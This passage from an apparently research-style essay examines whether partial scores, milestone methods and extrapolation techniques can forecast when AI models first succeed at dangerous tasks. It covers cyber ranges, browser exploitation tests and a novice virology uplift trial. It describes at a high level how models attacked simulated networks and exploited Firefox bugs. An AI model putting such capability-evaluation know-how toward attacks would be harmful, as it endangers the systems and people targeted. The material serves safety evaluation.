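The milestone estimate can have low variance and still be wrong, because the formula gives only the probability of finishing by the prescribed route. Suppose that in another 3% of runs, Agent A finds a copy of the file in an unprotected backup and never needs the administrator key. Its true success rate is then 5.6%, but the milestone estimate remains 2.6%, and more attempts would make testers more confident in that figure without correcting it.

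### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten harmless tasks with between two and eight milestones. In one, the agent had to calculate how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the distance to the Moon. In another, it searched folders of text files, each containing a puzzle that led to the next. The researchers deliberately chose tasks whose steps depend on one another, which should favour the method. They used GPT-4o for most of the harder tasks and GPT-3.5 for easier ones.

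Højmark and colleagues made 100 unaided runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. They started the milestone attempts from randomly chosen runs in which the agent itself had passed the previous milestone, whereas Phuong and colleagues had used a human-written solution to prepare the starting states.

The unaided runs were graded in two ways. Under idealised grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The prompts were the same for both.

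The observed success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval of the milestone estimate on one task under idealised grading and on seven under outcome grading. The table shows four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Idealised grading | Outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a script twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
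| Keep doubling a number | 95.2% | 96% | 96% |

On all ten tasks, the milestone estimate was lower than the success rate under outcome grading. Two of the seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance, since 100 runs measure a success rate only to within several points. Others, such as those on the folder and freon tasks, were far too large to be chance. The estimate for the doubling task, which leaves little room for another method, was almost exactly right.

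The gap could arise because an agent took another route, or because it completed every step but forgot to submit an intermediate value. In the second case, the agent also fails under idealised grading but may still give the right final answer. The cause makes little difference to a safety decision, because the attack would have worked either way.

Only the script task had a very low success rate, like a dangerous-capability test. It was also the only task whose estimate missed under idealised grading, and under outcome grading its estimate was too low by a factor of 30. One task is little evidence about rare successes in general, but rare successes are the reason for using milestones.

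Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow as tasks become more complex. A programmer debugging a large codebase, for example, can often start with any of several faults, but a fixed list of milestones covers only one order. The bias is also dangerous because it makes the estimated chance of success too low. A developer who wants to show that an attack is unlikely to succeed needs any error to be an overestimate. The clean-sheet bounds for the Gemini models have the same weakness.

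### Measuring expert help

If an agent never passes one of the milestones, the estimated product is again zero. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed a method called expert best-of-N. Whenever the agent has to act, the testers sample N possible continuations from the model and sort them by the probability the model assigns to them. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there.

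If the expert picks the continuation in position i, the method charges log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which corresponds to a probability of

1 / (i(i + 1))

The first position therefore counts as a probability of 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list. Multiplying the probabilities for all the expert's choices gives the estimated chance that the agent would have completed the task alone.

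The method never gives a step a factor above 1/2, even when nearly every continuation would make progress and the factor should be close to 1. So an agent that makes 20 easy decisions, with the expert accepting its first suggestion every time, gets an estimated success rate of about one in a million.

Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method with importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. Researchers sample in a way that makes the event more common, then multiply each result by p/q, where p is its normal probability and q is its probability under the altered sampling. The expert changes the odds in a similar way, but the factor 1/(i(i + 1)) depends only on the position in the list, so it does not correct for the size of that change.

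In their test, the expert had 16 continuations to choose from at each step. The researchers ran each task three times and averaged over the successful runs. Leaving out the failed runs should have raised the estimates, but they were still too low on all ten tasks. The estimate for the doubling task was 0.4%, although the agent completed it 96% of the time. The formula gives almost exactly that figure for eight first choices in a row, since (1/2)⁸ is 0.39%.

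The method also ranked tasks badly. It gave an estimate of 0.8% for the script task, which the agent completed in 3% of runs. That was higher than its estimates for the folder, freon and doubling tasks, which the agents completed in 79% to 96% of runs.

Changing how bits are converted to probabilities would not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding a trivial final step, such as printing "hello world", adds a bit of expert help and leaves the success rate almost unchanged. With enough trivial steps, an easy task requires as many bits as a hard one, and no formula can convert the same number of bits into two different success rates.

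Comparing two agents on the same task is safer, provided they make about the same number of decisions. In the six-step example, suppose each step takes one decision and the expert finds a good continuation for Agent A at positions 1, 1, 2, 10, 1 and 1. The help adds up to 13 bits. For Agent B, the positions are the same except that the last two are also 10, and the total is 25 bits. The ranking is right, but the implied success rates are far too low. A's implied rate is one in about 10,600, while its true rate is one in 39. B's implied rate is one in 32 million, while its true rate is one in 2,800.

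On tasks that do not divide into milestones, the expert can still bring out behaviour that an agent would rarely show alone. Recording where the expert had to choose a continuation far down the list would help testers find the hard steps. But reading several continuations at every step takes a lot of the expert's time.

### When a graded score creates its own floor

Graded scores do not always spread weak agents out. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, has a scoring rule that pushes them together near zero. The agent has to work out the controls and the goal for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines the score for a completed level by comparing the number of actions the agent took, a, with the number a typical successful person took, h:

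level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A level that the agent does not complete scores zero. If the person needed 10 actions, an agent scores 25% if it needs 20, 4% if it needs 50, and 1% if it needs 100. The agent that needs 100 would probably score zero in practice, because the foundation saves money by stopping official runs at five times the human number of actions. The lost credit is negligible, as the foundation says, but stopping the run also loses the information that the agent could complete the level.

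Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. This weighting and the squaring make scores near zero hard to interpret. The best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.50%. On a test set of 55 such games, an agent would score about that much if it either completed only the first level of every game, taking 3.7 times as many actions as a person, or matched the human number of actions on the first level of four games and completed nothing else. An agent that completed every level of every game with five times the human number of actions would score 4%.

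The foundation adopted the rule because it defines intelligence in terms of efficiency and wants to penalise agents that try actions until something works. Without the squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which the foundation considers too generous. In *momom2's shortform*, a critic on a discussion forum objects that the metric is nearly binary in practice. This is a fair description of how the rule treats slow agents but an exaggeration for agents close to human efficiency, since an agent that takes 20% more actions than the person still earns 69%.

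The score also depends heavily on which human the agent is compared with. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed its standard from the second-best human to the median human, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives as one reason that a single unlucky choice early in a level could dominate a player's score under the tighter standard. If the second-best person needed 10 actions on a level and the median person needed 14, an agent that needed 28 would have scored 13% before the change and 25% after it.

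An efficiency score makes sense in a test of dangerous capabilities if each extra action hurts the attacker, for example by raising the chance of detection. If attackers can take as many actions as they like, completion matters more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* lists completion and efficiency as separate criteria, and anyone who combines them into one score can also report the number of completed levels.

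### Conditions for a useful partial score

Testing whether step counts forecast full success requires evidence from successive models, but the design of the score limits how accurate such forecasts could be.

Every milestone that earns credit should be necessary for the task. Testers can check this by looking at successful runs by people or stronger models. If some of those runs skipped a milestone, it is optional, and multiplying the milestone success rates together will underestimate the chance of completing the task. Defining milestones by a result that every route must produce, such as having a copy of the file, rather than by the method used to get it, helps avoid this problem.

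The gaps in difficulty between steps should also be similar. If Agent A becomes perfect at the first two steps of the six-step task, its average count rises from 2.07 to 2.63, which looks like a clear advance, but its rate of full success rises only from 2.6% to 3.6%. If the agent instead doubles its success rate at step 4, from 10% to 20%, full success also doubles, to 5.2%, while the average count rises only to 2.16. Testers can divide a hard step into smaller ones if it has natural parts. They can also give the step more weight, but they have to guess how much until an agent has passed it.

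An agent that does nothing should score zero. Testers can check this by running a program that takes no actions and publishing its score. If the score is above zero, they can deduct points for damage from credit the agent earned elsewhere. This gives an inactive agent zero while still penalizing one that wrecks files.

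## Whether partial progress forecast full success in cyber and biology tests

A partial score works as a warning only if it rises before the first full success and helps someone predict when that success will come. AI models achieved several first successes in cybersecurity tests between April 2025 and the end of 2026, and records of partial progress exist for some of those tests. In biology, a laboratory trial recorded how far novices got, though almost none finished.

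### Sixteen steps out of 32

AISI runs some of its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. It describes one of them, "The Last Ones", as a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the steps fall into nine milestones.

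In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, becoming the first model to complete the range. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

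So the partial score did rise first, since Opus 4.6 was getting halfway before any model finished. But an average of 16 steps is compatible with very different end-to-end success rates:

| How the runs might go | Average steps | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Every run stops after step 16 | 16 | 0% |
| Each step succeeds 95.3% of the time, and one failure ends the run | 16 | 22% |
| Half of the runs finish and the other half fail at step 1 | 16 | 50% |

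Ten failed runs rule out the last row at 95% confidence. They also make the middle row doubtful, because a model with a 22% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 9% of the time. But they cannot distinguish the top row from a success rate of a few per cent, and the two suggest very different dates for the first success.

The first completed runs came when the average was only 22 of 32 steps, so anyone who expected the average to get close to 32 first would have predicted success too late. That average also includes the completed runs. Mythos Preview's three completed runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6, so the average rose largely because of the full successes it was supposed to predict.

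One possible explanation is a difficult stretch somewhere past the middle, with most runs that get past it finishing. Seven failed runs are too few to establish this. A list of where each run stopped would be more useful to a forecaster than the average, because it would show whether Opus 4.6 kept failing at the same place.

The trend also depends on the token budget, because step counts kept rising up to the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI gave Opus 4.5 and two other models 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, and it never ran GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7 beyond 10 million. A forecaster could therefore compare many models at 10 million tokens, which limits the newer models' step counts, or fewer models at 100 million.

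Even the improvement from three completions to six could be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and completed nine runs between them, the newer one would have completed at least six of the nine almost a fifth of the time.

### Where Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but the newer version did so in three of ten attempts in May.

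The April version got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. It may already have had that ability, or the newer version may have gained it along with whatever got it past the IT sections. Starting the April version from a prepared milestone beyond the IT sections would have helped to settle this.

Neither of AISI's two posts gives step counts for Cooling Tower, so readers had only a score of zero and no partial score from which to estimate when a model would complete it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes results from unnamed outside testers on ranges that closely resemble AISI's. It says that the model's failure to complete the industrial range within the token limit "bounded" the size of its improvement over earlier models. If that range was Cooling Tower, the bound held for about a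 month.

AISI noted afterwards that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do. A forecast based only on named releases would miss such a change.

### Easier challenges and shorter tasks

Testers can also measure partial progress by how well a model does on easier tasks. AISI sorts its self-contained security challenges into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In each challenge, the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2023 models had reached apprentice level, which corresponds to less than a year of experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete expert tasks, which typically need more than ten years.

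No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such challenges. Models reached the easier levels first, as expected, but the levels did not predict how long each step would take. AISI's April post charts expert-level results only for models since August 2025, after the first successes, so the chart cannot show whether practitioner scores had risen in a way that would have given warning.

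AISI's cyber time horizons are closer to a dated forecast. A time horizon is the estimated length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says its curve is not a prediction and that it does not know whether the two models are part of a new, faster trend.

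Someone could still have used the February estimate to predict when a model would first complete The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The range takes an expert 20 hours, which is 75 times as long, or just over six doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached 20 hours in early 2028, almost two years after Mythos Preview finished the range.

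Faster progress explains only part of this error. The horizon requires 80% reliability within 2.5 million tokens, while Mythos Preview finished 30% of its runs with up to 100 million tokens. Forecasts based on reliable performance with a small budget will usually date the first success with a large budget too late. Sonnet 4.5 also may not have been the best starting point.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies in *The AI Security Landscape* that recent models made a sudden jump from earlier trends. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year, which it says was largely correct. Extrapolation succeeded in this case, but it started from a score already far above zero, so the example does not show that anyone could have predicted the first success on a task that every model had failed.

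### A prediction about Zero Energy

After The Last Ones was solved, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to build. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not plant a route to the target. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

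The prediction was wrong. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every attempt.

Eleven successes in a row mean that GPT-6 Astra's success rate under the test conditions was at least 76%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's models therefore went from Sol's score of zero to a high success rate in one generation, with no intermediate model that succeeded occasionally. The underlying ability may not have jumped, though, since moderate gains at each step compound over a long task.

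It is also a flawed test of the prediction, because the models solved an easier version of the range than the one AISI had predicted they would fail. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than planned, though it did not give them login credentials. These runs therefore don't show how the models would have done on the range as designed.

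Milestones would have been hard to define here in any case. Diario TI reports that reviewers at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had found no complete route to the target in the network's design. Without a planned route along which to count an agent's steps, testers would have to work out afterwards which of its actions had brought it closer.

Other AISI forecasts also proved too low. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber capability during 2026 and that progress still outpaced them. Forecasts that are repeatedly too low suggest a problem with the method, not just bad luck.

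### Two grades of success in Firefox

The Firefox results are the most detailed evidence of how partial and full success relate. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) described tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could turn known flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. The attacks worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's usual defences.

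Anthropic then turned the task into a standard test of 250 attempts, five from each of 50 starting points. An attempt scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for full success. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 181 attempts and gained partial control in another 29, according to the blog post *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Opus 4.6's two successes in several hundred attempts came from the earlier, less controlled test, so they are not the right comparison for Mythos Preview's 181.

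Anthropic's system card describes the test and the grades in its text and shows the results in charts. *Firefox 147*, a web page about the test, transcribes the charts as percentages. The last column below shows full successes as a share of all attempts that got at least partial credit.

| Model and version of the test | Partial or full success | Full success | Share of successes that were full |
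|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all bugs | 4.4% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all bugs | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all bugs | 84.0% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, two easiest bugs removed | 12.0% | 0.8% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, two easiest bugs removed | 7.6% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, two easiest bugs removed | 85.2% | 4.4% | 5% |

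The counts of 181 and 29 match Mythos Preview's percentages with all the bugs included. They do not cover the harder version, which leaves out the two easiest bugs, so the figures of 85.2% and 4.4% depend on the transcription alone. The card's text does confirm the surprising result that Sonnet 4.6 did better on the harder version.

Opus 4.6's partial successes gave some warning that it could fully succeed. It got at least partial credit in 38 of 250 attempts and full credit in two. A test of only ten attempts would have had about a 92% chance of recording no full success, but only a 19% chance of recording no credit at all.

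The partial score would still have been a poor guide to the next model's rate of full success. Even a forecaster who knew that the next model would get at least partial credit in 84% of its attempts would have predicted full success in only 4.4% of attempts, if they assumed that the share of these that were full successes would stay at 5%. The next model, Mythos Preview, fully succeeded in 72.4%.

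On the harder version, the same assumption gives 4.5%, and Mythos Preview scored 4.4%. Its partial scores on the two versions were almost the same, but its rate of full success was sixteen times as high on the easier one. The partial score measures how often the model reaches the last stage, not how hard that stage is, and removing two bugs made the last stage much harder.

The 250 attempts are also less varied than they look. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever starting point the model had received. The 72.4% therefore mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview could find and exploit those two bugs. Without them, it still exploited others, but rarely.

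When the testers removed the two easiest bugs, Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 4.4% to 12.0%, and it overtook Opus 4.6. From a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised those bugs as promising, spent its effort on them and failed. Without them, it explored more widely. A rising partial score therefore suggests a more capable model only if the set of tasks has not changed.

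In their March post, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to last very long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month later, and the prediction proved right. But they gave no date or probability, and they based the prediction on the general rate of progress rather than on partial scores. As employees of the developer, they may also have already known something about the next model.

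A finer scale does not necessarily remove the difficulty. Anthropic has published results on ExploitBench, which covers 41 software environments and records 16 capabilities, grouped into tiers. All the models reached the lowest tier, but only those since Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next one. Anthropic calls the tier after that a "capability cliff". A model that has never passed a tier is at the floor of that tier, however many points it has earned on lower ones.

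Progress on one kind of test also doesn't reliably predict progress on another. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview performed about equally well on The Last Ones, with about 22 steps and three completions each. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, and that scores on the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were too close to the maximum to show the difference.

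### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people instead of models. Of 153 adults with little or no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

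The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI access managed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that the models did not help, because the floor reduced the trial's power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% (about 14 people) without AI and 40.4% (about 31 people) with it. A difference that large would have been statistically significant 90% of the time.

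Only five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Even twice as many finishers with AI, ten instead of five, would not have been enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rate they observed without AI, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Their 95% interval for the effect runs from about a quarter of the completion rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

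The AI group did, however, make more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. In a statistical model of how far each participant got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

They also pooled the completion results from all five tasks in a separate model, which estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That interval includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large benefit. This analysis gains precision by combining tasks, not by counting steps. For the core sequence alone, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

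The step results do not settle whether AI would help more novices finish. Everyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a lead on 21 steps is not 21 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose 60 people in one group and 50 in another begin a task, and each group loses a fifth of its remaining members at each step. The first group will lead at every step, by 48 to 40, then 38 to 32, even though its members had no advantage after the start. Hong and colleagues found that more people in the AI group began the tasks.

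The AI group led on every step except an important one, the final completion of the molecular cloning task, which is part of the core sequence. On that task, participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others did, but they requested the right materials about as often. Early progress can therefore reflect speed more than the skill needed to finish.

Other features of the trial complicate the step analysis. Participants chose which tasks to work on, some tasks opened only after others were complete, and the researchers released the tasks at different times. The researchers chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished. They had registered one partial outcome per task in advance, but these milestones came late in each task, so they had some of the same floor problem as the full scores.

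The evidence that AI helped is stronger for cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Scores on this core task were the furthest from zero, so the trial had its best chance of detecting an effect there.

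In a companion study to Hong and colleagues' work, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12.0% without AI and 27.0% with it. Both figures were too high, and the second was about five times the actual rate. AISI had underestimated how soon models would solve Zero Energy, but these forecasters overestimated how many novices would finish with AI's help, so experts do not always expect too little.

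### How to test partial scores as forecasts

Of these six cases, only The Last Ones has a published partial score from a model that always failed, followed by success from a later model under the same token limit. There is no record of anyone using its step counts to forecast when a model would succeed. The biology trial cannot show whether a lead on individual steps later becomes a lead in full completions, because that would require a second trial with later models.

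The cyber cases are not independent either. Mythos Preview was the first to finish both of AISI's older ranges, scored the 73% on expert challenges, and produced the jump in the Firefox results. A method that happened to predict this one model's abilities would have seemed to succeed four times. The two Astra models, which solved Zero Energy, come from the same developer and differ by one update.

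These cases are also a selective sample. They are well known largely because models succeeded, so they can't show how often partial scores rise without full success following. Models still score zero on some tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 security challenges it sorted by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, with large gains at the Easy, Medium and Hard levels, but neither solved any at the Elite level. Forecasters could record predictions now of when a model will first solve an Elite challenge.

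To find out whether partial scores help, testers would need to publish the following before they test the next models:

- the tasks, selected by a stated rule, such as every task on which all current models have a clean sheet, including those that look hopeless
- the starting conditions, tools, token limit and number of attempts, and what will happen to the forecast if the set-up proves faulty
- the step at which each run of the current models stopped
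- the probability that some model will complete each task within, say, six months, with one set of forecasts that uses partial scores and another that ignores them
- what the forecasters already know about unreleased models.

The essential step is to compare the two sets of forecasts. Suppose there are 20 unsolved tasks. A simple forecaster gives each a 20% chance of a first success within six months. A second forecaster looks at the milestones and gives a 40% chance to each of the ten tasks on which models have got furthest, and 5% to each of the other ten. Each forecast gets a Brier score, which here is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if solved, 0 if not).

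If models solve four of the ten promising tasks and none of the others, the simple forecaster has an average score of 0.16 and the one who used milestones has 0.12 (lower is better). If they solve two from each group, the simple forecaster still has 0.16, but the one who used milestones has 0.19. Every unsolved task counts, so a forecaster who relied on milestone scores that repeatedly gave false alarms would do worse than one who ignored them.

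## Predicting a first success from smaller and earlier models

Forecasters who distrust partial scores can instead look for full successes that are too rare to show up in an ordinary test. A small model might complete a task once in 50,000 attempts. If that rate rises predictably as models grow, a developer could estimate when successes will become common enough to notice.

### How PassUntil works

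*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method called PassUntil, which fixes the number of successes, r, in advance instead of the number of attempts, as most tests do. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and the model tries again until r answers have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

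The researchers set r as low as 1 or 2 and made at most 100,000 attempts at each question. A low r reduces computing time but tends to make the estimate too high. With r = 1 and a true success rate of 1%, the estimates would average about 4.7%, because a lucky pass on the first attempt gives an estimate of 100%.

They then derived how the success rate should change with model size. Suppose that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls with the number of parameters N as cᵢN^(−a), where cᵢ differs between tokens and a is the same for all of them. Hu and colleagues then multiply the token probabilities, as Schaeffer and colleagues did to explain apparent jumps. With PU for the PassUntil estimate and c for the sum of the cᵢ, this gives

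PU = exp(−c × N^(−a))

Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line:

log(−log PU) = log c − a × log N

A tester can therefore measure PU for several small models, plot log(−log PU) against log N, and extend the line to a larger model.

In an invented example, a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds in 0.001% of attempts, and a is 0.3. −log PU starts at 11.5, and each tenfold increase in model size roughly halves it. The table also shows the result that a test of 100 equally hard items, with one attempt at each, would give.

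| Parameters | −log PU | Success rate | Most likely score out of 100 | Chance of scoring zero | Average attempts until a first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 11.5 | 0.001% | 0 | 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 5.8 | 0.3% | 0 | 73% | 320 |
| 10 billion | 2.9 | 5.5% | 5 | 0.3% | 18 |
| 100 billion | 1.4 | 23% | 23 | almost none | 4 |

The ordinary test would probably give the two smaller models the same score of zero, while PassUntil would show a 300-fold difference between them. Even if the tester overestimated the smallest rate threefold, the predicted rate at 10 billion parameters would fall only from 5.5% to 4.1%. A bend in the line would change the forecast more. If *a* rose to 0.5 beyond 1 billion parameters, the 10-billion-parameter model would succeed 16% of the time.

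### What the law predicted and what it missed

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code and general text. They fitted the law to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of the largest.

| Test | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
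| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emoji), mixed series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract reports only the 0.05% error, the best of the four results. The researchers made these predictions by fitting a separate curve to each question. For the hardest questions, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer. Fitting a single line to the average scores gave errors of 9% to 21%. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in size, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest.

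Even so, an error of 19% on a success rate of 0.26% is a good result for a task on which an ordinary test would probably have recorded no successes. Lucky guesses can distort rates this low, so the researchers removed nine of the 50 film questions because the titles were common words, such as "It", which a weak model can produce by accident.

The law did not fit five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. Success rates on these five rose faster than a straight line, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They could fit a curve to the rise afterwards, but they did not predict it. On the other three tasks, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points for a useful fit.

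Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a task follows the law with its own value of a, the whole task improves more slowly than a straight line predicts, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits performance. Having many steps therefore doesn't explain the acceleration. A line fitted to small models would predict success too early on such a task, and too late on a task with accelerated emergence. To explain the acceleration, they propose that a model contains several internal mechanisms for a task, and that one which was weak in small models takes over in larger ones. They describe their test of this idea as superficial.

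The method has other limits:

- It needs a task that random guessing cannot pass. On a question with four options, a 25% guessing rate would swamp the small differences it is meant to detect.
- The derivation assumes that one way of writing the correct answer is far more probable than the others. The estimate r/K counts any answer that passes, but a network attack with many possible routes need not follow the law.
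- Hu and colleagues tested nothing larger than 2.4 billion parameters.

PassUntil is also hard to apply to agents because repeated runs can use so many tokens. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, 100,000 runs of a cyber range could use ten trillion. Testers could more easily apply it to a short step of the attack, starting the agent from a prepared milestone.

### Extrapolating to more attempts

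Some methods keep the model fixed and predict what it would achieve with more attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) estimates pass@k for a k much larger than the number of attempts made at each problem. The common approach is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, then extend it. The paper reports that this often predicted pass rates above 100%.

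They assume instead that the success rates of the problems in a benchmark follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that best explain the recorded successes and failures. The forecast is then

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. For large k, the result depends mostly on how many problems have success rates close to zero, so the method directs each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far.

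The researchers checked the method against records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Across models and datasets, its forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts came closest to the true values. Because they had only 10,000 attempts per problem, the researchers could not check it on success rates below one in 10,000.

The method uses a beta distribution, which gives every problem some chance of success, so it predicts that the model will eventually solve every problem. But if every recorded attempt at every problem failed, the best fit sets all the success rates to zero, and the forecast is zero for any k. The method can therefore extrapolate only from a benchmark with some successes.

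*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) raises a more general difficulty. If testers make n attempts per problem, the results determine only n facts about how success rates vary between problems, however many problems there are. Suppose that a model gets one attempt at each of a million problems and solves 1% of them. These three benchmarks would all produce that result:

| Success rates in the benchmark | pass@1 | pass@100 |
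|---|---|---|
| Every problem has a rate of 1% | 1% | 63% |
| A beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 19.8 | 1% | about 30% |
| The model always solves 1% of problems and never the rest | 1% | 1% |

The paper does not reject such forecasts, but recommends reading them alongside the full range of values that the data allow.

The forecasts also treat attempts as independent, so they don't account for an attacker who learns from failures. They don't cover longer attempts either, which can succeed where repeated short ones cannot. For this reason, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures the chance of success over k runs of up to T turns each.

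### Extrapolating to rarer prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also varies the prompt. A developer might test a few hundred harmful requests and want to know whether any of 100,000 would work. For each request, the researchers measure the probability p that the model produces the harmful output, then convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which is the PassUntil transformation with its sign reversed.

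They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small observations. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one called the Gumbel. Under this assumption, the score that one query in n exceeds rises linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

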